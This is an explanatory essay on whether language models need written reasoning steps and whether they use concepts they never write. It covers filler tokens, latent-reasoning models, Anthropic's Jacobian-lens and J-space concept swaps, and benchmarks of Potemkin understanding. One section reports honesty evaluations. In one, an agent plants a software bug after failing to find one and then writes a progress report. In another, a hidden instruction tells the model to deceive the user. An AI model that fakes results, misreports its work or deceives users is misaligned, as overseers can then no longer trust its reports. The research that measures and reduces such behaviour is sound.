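Filler can help a lot with some short problems. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) used chains of equations such as *x* = 51 and *y* = 2*x* − 21, and asked for a value like 3*y* − 79. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31 to 61 percent. Greenblatt had found no significant benefit for the same model on his own arithmetic problems, so the choice of task matters. On Brauer and colleagues' tasks, filler helped only when it came after the question, as we would expect if tokens cannot attend to later ones.

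In most of these experiments the researchers supplied the filler, and the model processed it all at once. Brauer and colleagues also had Kimi K2.5 write its own, which takes one pass per token. Its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7 percent to 39.2 percent with 25 dots and 45.8 percent with 25 numbers. But these passes don't add serial depth either, because a token that would be the same whatever the model had worked out can't carry a result back to the first layer. When Brauer and colleagues examined the activations, the calculation looked more like a single pass spread over many positions than like a written solution.

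The content of written steps matters much more on harder problems. In a study by He and colleagues, open reasoning models finished their chains of thought, but the researchers then replaced the text with filler and made the models answer at once. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on competition problems from MATH-500, and by as much as 82 points on a harder contest. Part of this loss might come from giving the models input unlike anything in their training, but shuffling the sentences, which is also unusual, lowered accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling the individual tokens did as much harm as removing them.

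The order of the steps still mattered while the model was writing them, because each step depended on earlier ones. By the time the steps were shuffled, one of the sentences usually stated the answer, and the model only had to find that sentence.

### How much a token can carry

Passing results through tokens looks wasteful. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits, because 2 to the power of 17 is about 131,000. If the same model represents each position with 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, those numbers occupy 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Vera calls the reduction from internal state to text irreversible, since many different states can lead to the same token.

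But the usable content is less than the 65,536 bits of storage. A kitchen scale that displays a weight to ten decimal places hasn't measured it that precisely. Two activations can differ in their last few bits without affecting any later layer, and most of the possible combinations of numbers never arise. A detail is useful only if earlier layers can produce it reliably and later ones can read it.

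In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) trained one model to compress worked solutions into a set of numbers and another to turn the numbers back into text. The second model recovered 96.8 percent of the solutions exactly from 4,096 numbers and 99.4 percent from 16,384. A further model then had to generate such numbers from a question alone and use them to answer it. Its accuracy was 47.1 percent with the smaller set and 25.4 percent with the larger one. The larger set stored more detail, but the model also had to generate all of that detail correctly.

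Adding random errors during compression made the stored solutions less exact but improved accuracy. Across 66 versions of the system, how well the numbers preserved a solution was almost unrelated to how useful they were for finding one.

The figure of 17 bits can also be misleading, because it applies to one token and a chain of thought may contain thousands. Choosing a token doesn't erase the activations behind it, which higher layers at later positions can still read. Sometimes one token is enough to record the whole result of a step, as when the result is 340 and the model writes the token "340".

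### Sending activations back instead of words

A model that could return its activations to the first layer would gain serial depth without choosing any words. Several research groups have built such models. The best known is Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta made from GPT-2 in 2024. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that Coconut uses its final activation as the next input, in place of a token's embedding.

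Quanta Magazine reports that on one logic test, Coconut was as accurate as a version of GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning, and used about a tenth as many steps. On another, Coconut scored 97 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for the GPT-2 version. It did worse on elementary mathematics, scoring 34 percent to the other model's 43 percent. Hao attributes Coconut's success to the model being able to keep several possibilities open, whereas writing a step down commits it to one.

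However, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, found that Coconut often gives the same answers to logic problems when it skips the returned activations. Its advantage on those problems may therefore come from its training, or the problems may be too easy to require several steps. They also found that CODI, a similar system that learns alongside a model that writes its steps, scored 42.2 percent on the mathematics problems, about the same as written reasoning at 41.6 percent.

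Another approach is to run some layers more than once. Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland built an eight-layer model whose middle four layers can repeat. Running those four layers 25 times makes the model effectively 104 layers deep. The model stops when another repetition would barely change the activations, so it can spend more computation on some questions than on others.

For a while these methods seemed to work only in small models. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that earlier systems fell behind written reasoning in models with more than a billion weights, and that the gap grew with size. The paper's system, LOTUS, reserves a block of positions for each step of a solution and runs the whole model over all the blocks several times. In a model with three billion weights, it came within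 one percentage point of written reasoning on grade-school mathematics. Its reasoning was 2.5 times as fast as writing the steps as short calculations, and 6.9 times as fast as writing them in full sentences.

The system that Ouali and colleagues published in October 2026 refines random numbers into a compressed solution. It reached 97 percent of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time. These models are small and were trained mainly on elementary mathematics, so it isn't clear whether the methods would match written reasoning on the long problems where large models depend on it most.

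Models that repeat their layers also have the same limits on serial depth. He et al. show that a model that repeats its layers a fixed number of times still can't solve the shell game for every length. The number of repetitions has to grow with the length of the game, just as the number of written steps does.

### What words add

Serial depth doesn't require words, since it can come from returned activations or from tokens that aren't words. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes a model that reasons in special tokens with no meaning in any human language. Serial depth requires only that each step depends on what the model has just worked out and that the next pass can use the result.

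Another advantage of ordinary words and numerals is that they are exact. If a model's activations point mostly to 340 but slightly to 350, choosing the token "340" removes the uncertainty, and the next pass starts from a clean input. If the activations are fed back instead, they keep the small error, which may grow over several steps. Ouali and colleagues have some evidence for this. Answers were right 47.1 percent of the time when their model gave them directly from its compressed solution, and 53.2 percent of the time when a decoder wrote the same solution out in tokens. They think the decoder can turn a slightly wrong set of numbers into a well-formed solution. The gap stayed at about six points when they used a smaller decoder, so the decoder's size probably doesn't explain it.

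Exactness can also cause errors. If the model wrongly chooses "350", later steps will start from that number unless the model notices the mistake and corrects it in writing. An activation that kept both possibilities might have led to the right answer.

Words also make reasoning easier to learn. People have written down many proofs, recipes and worked examples, and a model that writes its steps can imitate them directly. Nobody has a comparable collection of activations. Even the methods that avoid words while solving a problem needed them during training. LOTUS learned by matching its activations to written steps, and Ouali and colleagues' system learned by compressing written solutions.

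Finally, people can read and check the written steps, although the steps may not match how the model reached its answer. Being able to check them helps whoever is supervising the model, but it doesn't by itself make the model better at the problem.

Writing steps down therefore does enable a model to solve long problems, as long as "writing" includes tokens that aren't words. The claim that writing also enables a model to have a concept is much less convincing. A model that writes "17 × 20 = 340" has to multiply before it can write the result, so the written line can help with the next step but can't be what first allowed the model to multiply.

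## Concepts a model uses without writing them

The constitutive reading ties having a concept to writing the words for it. This already looks doubtful, since models can multiply four-digit numbers without writing any steps, but a correct product doesn't show which intermediate results a model used. Researchers can test the reading more directly by finding a concept in a model's activations while the model writes about something else, then altering its representation there to see whether the answer changes.

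### Thinking about aquariums

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asked several Claude models to write a particular sentence. He told them either to think or not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing it. He then measured how closely the activations at the sentence's tokens matched a pattern that stood for aquariums.

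The match was closer when he told a model to think about aquariums than when he told it not to, but both instructions raised it above its usual level. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked much like a direct instruction. Every model he tested showed these basic results. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of them, the match fell back to its usual level by the final layer, so the concept had practically no influence on the words they wrote.

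Other researchers have found similar results. *Did I See It or Think It?* reports that something about a violin was active in a model while it wrote about a dog. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on the internal workings of language models, had moderate success with a similar test on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. He describes it in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of expert responses.

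Lindsey himself suggests a mundane explanation. The word "aquariums" is in the instruction, and some of the model's attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, probably draw on earlier text fairly indiscriminately, which would bring a trace of the word to every later token. An instruction to think about aquariums might also mark the text as worth attending to, which would strengthen the trace. He suspects that models developed this mechanism to handle ordinary requests to talk about a topic. If so, the experiment may show only that a model can maintain a trace of a word, not that it does anything with the concept.

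Wes Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, ran a version of the experiment that partly supports this explanation. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they report that mentioning a topic or a sum was enough to make it appear in the activations on most trials. Telling the model to concentrate on it added only a little to the effect of the mention, and telling the model not to think about it changed almost nothing. But the concept appeared much less often when they told the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task.

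Tagging can't explain another of their results, though. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", they found "nine" in the activations of some layers and "seven" in those of later ones. Neither number was in the instruction or the sentence, so attention couldn't have copied them from earlier text, and the model had done the calculation while copying the sentence.

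### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee and colleagues found these numbers with a new method, the Jacobian lens, which turns the activations at a middle layer into a list of words. A model does something similar at its last layer, where the matrix *W* gives every token a score. An existing method, the logit lens, applies *W* directly to a vector from a middle layer. It works fairly well in later layers but often gives nonsense in earlier ones, because the layers don't all store information in the same form. The Jacobian lens converts the middle-layer vector into the form that the last layer uses before applying *W*.

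To work out the conversion, imagine changing one number in an activation very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and slightly alters the final vector at that token and at every later one. A Jacobian is a table of all such effects, with an entry for how much each number at the top changes in response to each number in the middle. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these tables for 1,000 samples of text, each 128 tokens long, and averaged them:

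*J* = average of (∂*h*<sub>final, t′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>middle, t</sub>)

Here *h*<sub>middle, t</sub> is the activation at a given layer and token position *t*, and *h*<sub>final, t′</sub> is the final vector at the same position or a later one, *t′*. The average covers all such pairs of positions in all the samples. Each layer has its own *J*, and the lens is then the model's usual last step with *J* inserted:

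lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

The "norm" is the rescaling step that the earlier formula for the next token left out. The result ranks the whole vocabulary. The top words are the ones that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

The averaging matters because the same activation can have different effects in different texts. Strengthening an activation that stands for a spider might make "8" more likely in a question about legs and "web" more likely in a story about a cellar. Over 1,000 samples, these effects should mostly cancel out, leaving the activation's general effect of making the model more likely to output "spider" if the subject comes up.

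An older method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's final output from its middle layers, and it tends to give the answer without the intermediate steps. On one question whose answer was "red", it gave "red" from early on. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red", which looks much more like the steps of working out the answer.

The method gives one direction in the activations for each token in the vocabulary. J-space is the set of points that are sums of positive amounts of a limited number of these directions, usually no more than 25. Gurnee and colleagues chose that limit because about 25 directions are typically active at a time. Without a limit, J-space could include every possible activation, because a vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation contains numbers. The part of an activation that lies in J-space is defined as the point in J-space nearest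 to it.

J-space never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in Sonnet 4.5's activations, and it had meaningful content only from a little over a third of the way up the model until shortly before the end. 25 directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, since "ocean", "fish" and "whale" may all be active when the model has read only the word "shark". When the model read lists of unrelated words, J-space held about six of them at any point across all these layers, and only one or two in the single layer that the researchers examined.

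### Swapping one concept for another

Finding "spider" in an activation doesn't show that the model uses it. Anthropic compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. To rule it out, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another. Suppose an activation has a strength of 5 in the "spider" direction and 1 in the "ant" direction. They change these to 1 and 5 and leave the rest of the activation alone. In symbols:

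*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h* + *V*(*c*<sub>swapped</sub> − *c*)

*V* contains the two directions, *c* the two strengths and *c*<sub>swapped</sub> the same strengths in the opposite order.

Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which it completed with "8". When they replaced the concept "spider" with "ant" inside the model, its top answer became "6". The model wrote neither word in either case. This is a real version of the imagined paint-mixing experiment. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps changed the top answer to the correct one for the new concept 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 percent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

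This could be misleading in two ways. The "spider" direction might partly encode "8", so that swapping the animals also swaps the answers. Or the model might not be taking two steps. Nanda gives the example of a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. A model could combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" and arrive at Paris without first working out that the country is France. If either explanation were right, swapping the middle step should start to work at about the same layer as swapping the answers. In Sonnet 4.5 it started to work earlier, by about 17 percent of the model's depth, which suggests that the model identified the spider before working out how many legs it has.

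Nanda's own results were less clear. In Qwen, swapping the answers always worked better than swapping the middle steps. He thinks his questions were too easy and relied too much on closely related pairs such as France and Paris. He also could not reproduce the findings on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of mistakes in his experiments or because Qwen is a weaker model. He did reproduce some other findings, including those on translation, and he is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results. The evidence that models use steps they don't write out is considerably stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

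A concept can also affect what a model writes before the model writes the word for it. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "night", Sonnet 4.5 wrote a second line ending in "the coming fight". "Fight" was already in J-space at the start of the second line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "light", the line ended in "the morning light" instead. The swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

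In another experiment, the model needed a concept to avoid writing its name. The researchers showed it sentences that suggested something without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked it to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier layers of J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but it made the model about five times as likely to name France by mistake when asked for another country. Removing an unrelated country's direction had a much smaller effect. This suggests that the concept doesn't exist only in the writing of the word, since the model also uses it to avoid writing that word.

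### Which tasks a swap affects

A model that has the concept of France should be able to use it for more than one purpose. Anthropic reports that after a single kind of swap, from France to China, Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. This resembles what the generality constraint requires, because one component combines with several others.

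The swap is less reliable outside geography. Gurnee and colleagues tried 192 swaps on questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, and 76 produced the right new answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries worked, but none of the 48 between numbers did. The failures mostly involved concepts that were already weak in J-space before the swap. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or its representations of them may not match the tokens for number words.

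Some uses of a concept don't depend on J-space at all. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in one language and swapped that language for another while the model read the question. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were as follows:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
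| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway, after researchers insert a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The same division appeared across eight passages. "Spanish" was active in J-space during all of these tasks, but it made a difference only when the model had to name the language or infer something from it. To continue the passage, the model must have used information about the language that the swap did not change.

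Line length is a more extreme example. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with regular line breaks, it breaks its own lines at about the right place, so it must keep track of how long they are. Yet no numbers appeared in J-space as it wrote, and changing any number in the forties to one in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and numbers did appear in J-space. After the same change, it answered "65". When asked only for the first letter of the number, it answered "F", for "forty-six", and "S" after the change. So the model can use a line's length without having the number in J-space, and can bring the number there when a question requires it.

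### Removing the contents of J-space

Swaps change one concept at a time. Gurnee and colleagues also tested what a model can do without most of its J-space, by removing the ten strongest directions at every token across a range of layers. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, since removing those could have made the model fail only because it couldn't say the answer.

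Sonnet 4.5 remained fluent, and most of its predictions on ordinary text changed little. But on questions with an unstated middle step, where it is normally almost always right, its accuracy fell to nearly zero when they removed the directions from the widest range of layers. They also tested 14 tasks, with these results:

- The model did about as well as usual at answering multiple-choice questions, finding answers in a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences were grammatical and picking the odd one out.
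- It fell well below Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact, at completing analogies, summarising, translating, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets, answering trivia questions and answering questions with an unstated middle step.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving abilities as automatic and the others as flexible. The division isn't very sharp, since factual knowledge survived when the model could choose from a list but not when it had to produce the answer. They say they can't yet predict which tasks will need J-space. Tasks that need a longer answer or more steps may also be easier to disrupt by any kind of damage, so the size of the losses doesn't measure only how much each task depends on concepts.

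Grade-school mathematics is a better comparison because the problems are the same whether or not the model writes out its steps. The removal did much less harm when the model wrote them out than when it had to answer immediately. Once the model has written "340", it no longer has to hold the number in J-space. This fits the enabling reading and suggests that, besides adding serial depth, written steps can partly serve the same function as J-space.

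The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggested testing how long a model can retain something without writing it. They describe a version, devised by Lindsey, in which the first word of a sequence determines the last and the number of irrelevant words in between varies. For example, whenever "violin" comes first, "river" comes last. In preliminary results, removing J-space made the model worse at supplying the last word when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent.

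### Training a model on what it would say if interrupted

If a model reasons silently with things it could say, changing what it would say should also change how it reasons. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They collected 10,000 unfinished tasks, stopped each at a random point and added a question asking the model to reflect, for example on what principles it should be considering. They had the model write a thoughtful answer using principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Then they trained the model to give such answers without being shown the principles. They trained it only on these reflections, never on how to carry out the tasks.

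The researchers then tested the model without interrupting it. In one test, the model had to write a progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. The model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another test, the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive the user, and the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Words such as "honestly" and "truth" had become more active in J-space, even though the model wrote no reflections during the tests.

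Removing 176 such words from J-space raised the first score back to 0.22 but left the untrained model's score at 0.25. In the deception test, removing 63 words reversed only part of the improvement, raising the trained model's score to 0.23. It also raised the untrained model's score to 0.48.

This is good evidence that ideas a model has learned to express can affect what it does when it isn't expressing them, but weaker evidence for J-space in particular. Nanda points out that many theories about how models work could have inspired the same training. For instance, training on thousands of honest reflections might make a model more honest in general, regardless of which part of it stores the change. The removal test helps answer this objection for the progress reports, where it undid nearly all of the improvement, but it helps less for the deception test.

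### How far the method builds words in

A model can therefore use concepts that it never writes down. Yet every pattern in J-space has a word attached, and Anthropic concludes that Claude's workspace "is built almost entirely out of words". This could still lend some support to the idea that models without mental images think in words. But the Jacobian lens detects only patterns linked to words, so it could give this result even if the workspace also contained concepts of other kinds.

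Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long wrote a response for Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or matter morally. They think there is strong evidence that models can report and reason with some of their representations. But they point out that a model may have a concept for sheepdogs, even though the word might not be a single token, and separate concepts for a dog that does something and a dog that has something done to it. Meanwhile, its vocabulary has separate tokens for "dog", "Dog" and "DOG", and others for punctuation marks. J-space would then only partly match the model's concepts.

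They also suspect that some of J-space's special properties are unsurprising. Gurnee and colleagues found that the next layer can amplify J-space directions about ten times as much as random ones. But the lens selects directions for their effects on what the model later writes, so we should expect it to find influential ones, and these might have little else in common.

Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem in some of their work by identifying concepts without the lens. They recorded the model's activations when they asked it to talk about a concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each result into the part inside J-space and the part outside. The inside part accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the variation. When they asked the model to think of, say, a sport and then name it, swapping the inside parts of two concepts put the new concept among the model's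 five most likely answers 59 percent of the time. Swapping the outside parts did so 5 percent of the time, although they made both changes equally large.

The researchers ran a similar test on the unstated middle steps of 90 questions. Swapping the parts inside J-space changed the answer 61 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the parts outside it. Even the 28 percent seems to have depended mostly on J-space, because it fell to 6 percent when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering J-space at later layers. So the importance of J-space isn't just a result of how they searched for it. But they had chosen concepts with one-word names, and the model had to answer in words, so these experiments can't show how a model handles a concept that has no name.

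To look for longer names, Gurnee and colleagues used another method, which they call the template lens, to compute directions for about 12,700 common words, including many that take up more than one token. The template lens showed "blackmail" where the Jacobian lens had shown only "black". Using it to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, which swapping the first tokens of the two names had not done. However, the method still has to start from a list of words.

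Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda and his co-workers found these phrases in its J-space after ambiguous sentences, such as lines of poetry and crossword clues. Qwen normally explained a pun about a boiled egg being hard to beat, but when the researchers suppressed the phrases, it praised the egg's nutritional value. These are early results, and Nanda picked the sample replies to be illustrative. He suspects that English-language models have similar patterns that the lens can't find, because no single English token means "what does it mean". If he is right, some concepts are missing from J-space because the tokeniser has no single token for them, not because the model can't represent them.

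It is also possible that models really do favour patterns linked to words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is because a language model can only produce tokens. Any result it reaches must eventually affect its choice of words, so storing results in a form close to words from the start would be convenient. They predict that models that can generate images might develop a visual part of J-space. Looking for one would be a useful test, though researchers would need a version of the lens that could detect it.

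Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the research. On their theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many parts of the brain can use, and being able to report it is the usual sign that it has. They think J-space makes concepts available in a similar way. They also note that activity in J-space tends to be concentrated in a few patterns, as we would expect if a system of continuous numbers were imitating separate symbols. They have argued that human thought uses symbols too, in something like Fodor's language of thought. On that view, a model could have symbols for its concepts that aren't English words.

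### Articulated and articulable

A thought is articulated once someone has put it into words, and articulable if they could do so. At any given moment, most of what people know is articulable but not articulated. For example, someone who hasn't mentioned their childhood address for years can still give it if asked.

The spider experiment is very hard to reconcile with the constitutive reading, which requires a model to write out its concepts. A defender could count the "spider" pattern as a kind of inner writing, but the reading would then mean only that something must happen inside a model when it uses a concept, which nobody denies.

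A weaker claim is that a model can reason with a concept only if it could put the concept into words. This fits the evidence much better, and it is close to Brandom's view that having a concept involves being able to use a word. One experiment shows what this ability looks like inside a model. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that they might have implanted a thought in it, and strengthened the "lightning" direction while it read their message. This made the word available without forcing the model to write it right away. The model wrote "lightning" when it came to name the thought, but not earlier in its reply.

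A pattern that makes a word available need not consist of that word. Researchers could identify pain in people as whatever state makes them likely to say "ouch", but that wouldn't mean pain is made of words. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" were active in J-space. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the model's answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". So the "big" pattern can influence an answer that contains no English. It may stand for a concept of size that the two languages share, with "big" as the nearest label in the vocabulary. Nanda is more cautious about this result, because words with the same meaning in different languages may have similar directions anyway.

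The line-length experiment is a problem even for the weaker claim, if knowing a line's length counts as having a concept of it. While the model was breaking lines, the number wasn't in J-space, so it wasn't ready to be put into words. The model could still give the number when asked, so the number was articulable in a looser sense. A defender of the weaker claim could also say that responding to a line's length is a skill, and that the model has a concept of the length only when it can use it in reasoning. That distinction is reasonable under the generality constraint, because a count that could only trigger line breaks would not combine with anything else.

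A model may also be able to report a result without being able to report how it reached it. Dehaene and Naccache mention earlier research in which a model's account of how it added two numbers bore little relation to how it actually did so. People often explain their own behaviour wrongly too. It is harder to find out whether a model has concepts that it could never put into words. The Jacobian lens is poorly suited to this question because, for a concept that no word in the vocabulary names, it might show a scatter of related words or nothing recognisable.

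## Defining a concept and applying it

A model can use the concept of a spider without writing the word. It might also write well about a concept it can't use. That would be a problem for the evidential reading, on which a clear definition of haiku lets an observer infer that the model has the concept. The obvious test is to ask models to define a concept and then apply it.

### Why definitions work as a test for people

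Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They treat a concept as a set of rules for sorting examples. Haiku is a concept because its rules separate haiku from other poems. "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809" is only a fact, because it gives no general rule for sorting.

Nobody can check how a student would classify every possible poem, so teachers ask a few questions and infer the rest. Mancoridis and colleagues think this works because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will make the same mistake when defining haiku, writing them and judging other people's, so one good question is enough to expose it.

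To make this precise, let an interpretation *f* label every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let *f*\* be the correct interpretation. *H* is the set of interpretations that people might actually hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* for which the following is true:

if *f* is in *H*, and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

A person who answers every question in *S* correctly must understand the concept, because no human misunderstanding is consistent with those answers. In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues use a correct definition alone as the keystone.

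The condition that *f* is in *H* is essential, because a model that misunderstands a concept in a way people never do could answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the same name. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, correctly said that it didn't.

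The same reasoning applies to exams written for people. A model that passes one will probably do well on similar exam questions, but we can't assume it can do everything else a person with the same mark could do.

### Thirty-two concepts

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model first defined every concept, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. The models then had three kinds of task:

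- **Classifying:** They had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme).
- **Generating:** They had to produce an example that met extra conditions. For instance, it might have to involve friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** They had to change something so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for example by completing a haiku with a missing part.

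Counting only concepts that a model had defined correctly, the failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The first figure doesn't mean that 55 percent of the answers were wrong. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for guessing:

failure rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

The models classified about 72.5 percent of the examples correctly, so their doubled error rate is 2 × (1 − 0.725) = 0.55. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that doubling inflates the numbers, so it halves them all. But the figures for generating and editing were never doubled, so the models did fail those tasks about 40 percent of the time.

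The results differ a lot by field. These are the percentages of wrong answers, averaged over the seven models, without the doubling:

| Field | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

### What the failures show

Models were best at classifying in game theory but worst at generating there, and the reverse was true for psychological biases. This suggests that they didn't fail simply because they lacked the concepts, since we would then expect them to do badly at both tasks in the same fields. The difficulty of the tasks must explain part of this pattern. To illustrate Pareto optimality, for example, a model had to fill in a three-by-three table of payoffs so that an exact number of outcomes couldn't be improved for one player without hurting the other. A student who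 understood the idea well might need several attempts.

Some of the literary concepts (haiku, Shakespearean sonnets, slant rhymes and anapests) pose a different problem, because they depend on how words sound and a model reads tokens. Someone deaf from birth may know what a rhyme is and still be unable to tell whether "cough" rhymes with "bough". We would say that she has the concept but lacks some of the information she needs to apply it.

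The psychological examples are open to dispute. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and psychologists voted on whether each poster showed a particular bias. It isn't always clear whether a worried boyfriend is showing "naive cynicism", so a model whose answer differed from the majority's may still have understood the term.

The biggest gap in the study is that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks as the models. Instead, they show selected mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. The LessWrong critic points out that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that other people can give good examples of things they can't define. The critic still doubts that people would fail as often as the models did.

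Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the point about memorising. In a further analysis, they required a model both to define the concept and to classify several examples correctly before they tested it on ten more. This stricter requirement improved performance on the later examples only modestly.

The study is good evidence that these models can define a concept correctly and still misapply it. It is much weaker evidence that they had no grasp of the concepts, since they classified examples well above chance. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, got about 91 percent of the game theory examples right.

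### Whether models agree with themselves

Someone who wrongly thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will still judge her own haiku to be correct. Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models had a consistent misunderstanding of this kind or no settled understanding at all. They asked each of nine models for five true and five false examples of each concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether its own examples were genuine.

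The average inconsistency score was 0.22, which is also doubled, so the models contradicted their own answers about 11 percent of the time. The rate was more than 30 percent for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 2 percent or less for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

Mancoridis and colleagues take the disagreements to show that models hold conflicting versions of a concept. A model might instead have one version and sometimes fail to apply it, just as a pianist who knows a tune can play a wrong note and notice it. GPT-4o's failed rhyme looks more like this second case, since the model identified the mistake when asked.

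In a second procedure, models that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them and graded the answers. They also graded versions to which they had deliberately added an error. One question concerned two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. Claude answered correctly that they were third cousins, then marked its answer wrong. Across all nine models, the grades were wrong about 31 percent of the time. Doubling that rate gives the score of 0.62.

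Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on Potemkin understanding, because a model might also mark wrong answers as correct without anyone noticing. But an arithmetic error would also count as a failure, even if the model understood the concept. The score for o3-mini was 0.66, although it had almost never disagreed with its own examples, so the two procedures probably measure different things.

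In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (June 2026), Mancoridis and Hitzig tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They ran 3,951 tests across ten models and 491 concepts. In one kind of test, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answer the question. Sometimes a model rewrote the question successfully but then chose a different option.

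Agreement scores run from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. The models averaged 0.89 when judging examples they had meant to be valid and 0.67 when judging ones they had meant to be invalid. The 2025 average for valid and invalid examples together was 0.78 on the same scale, exactly halfway between, so the newer group was not obviously more consistent. The comparison is rough because the concepts and instructions differed. GPT-4o had the worst score in 2025 but was close to perfect on several of the 2026 tests, which suggests that the choice of concepts and wording matters a great deal.

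A model can also be consistent and wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared these consistency scores with how often models repeated known medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models with higher scores repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for medical exam scores. Within a single model, however, being consistent about a concept didn't predict mistakes about it. With only ten models, some other difference between them could explain the pattern, such as a tendency to say yes. A model that approved everything would always accept its own valid examples, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from real consistency.

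### Later tests of the same gap

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 2025 benchmark on current models, but several 2026 studies test for the same gap in other ways.

*KLEAR* (2026) is a Korean benchmark whose questions require the same knowledge at each level but increasingly demanding uses of it. None of the eight models did better at the hardest level than at the middle one. In three Korean models, failures to apply knowledge rose from 37.3 percent of errors at the easiest level to 76.9 percent at the hardest, while failures of knowledge fell from 41.8 to 14.3 percent. Statements about how to apply the knowledge improved every model's accuracy at the hardest level, by 2.9 to 15.3 percentage points.

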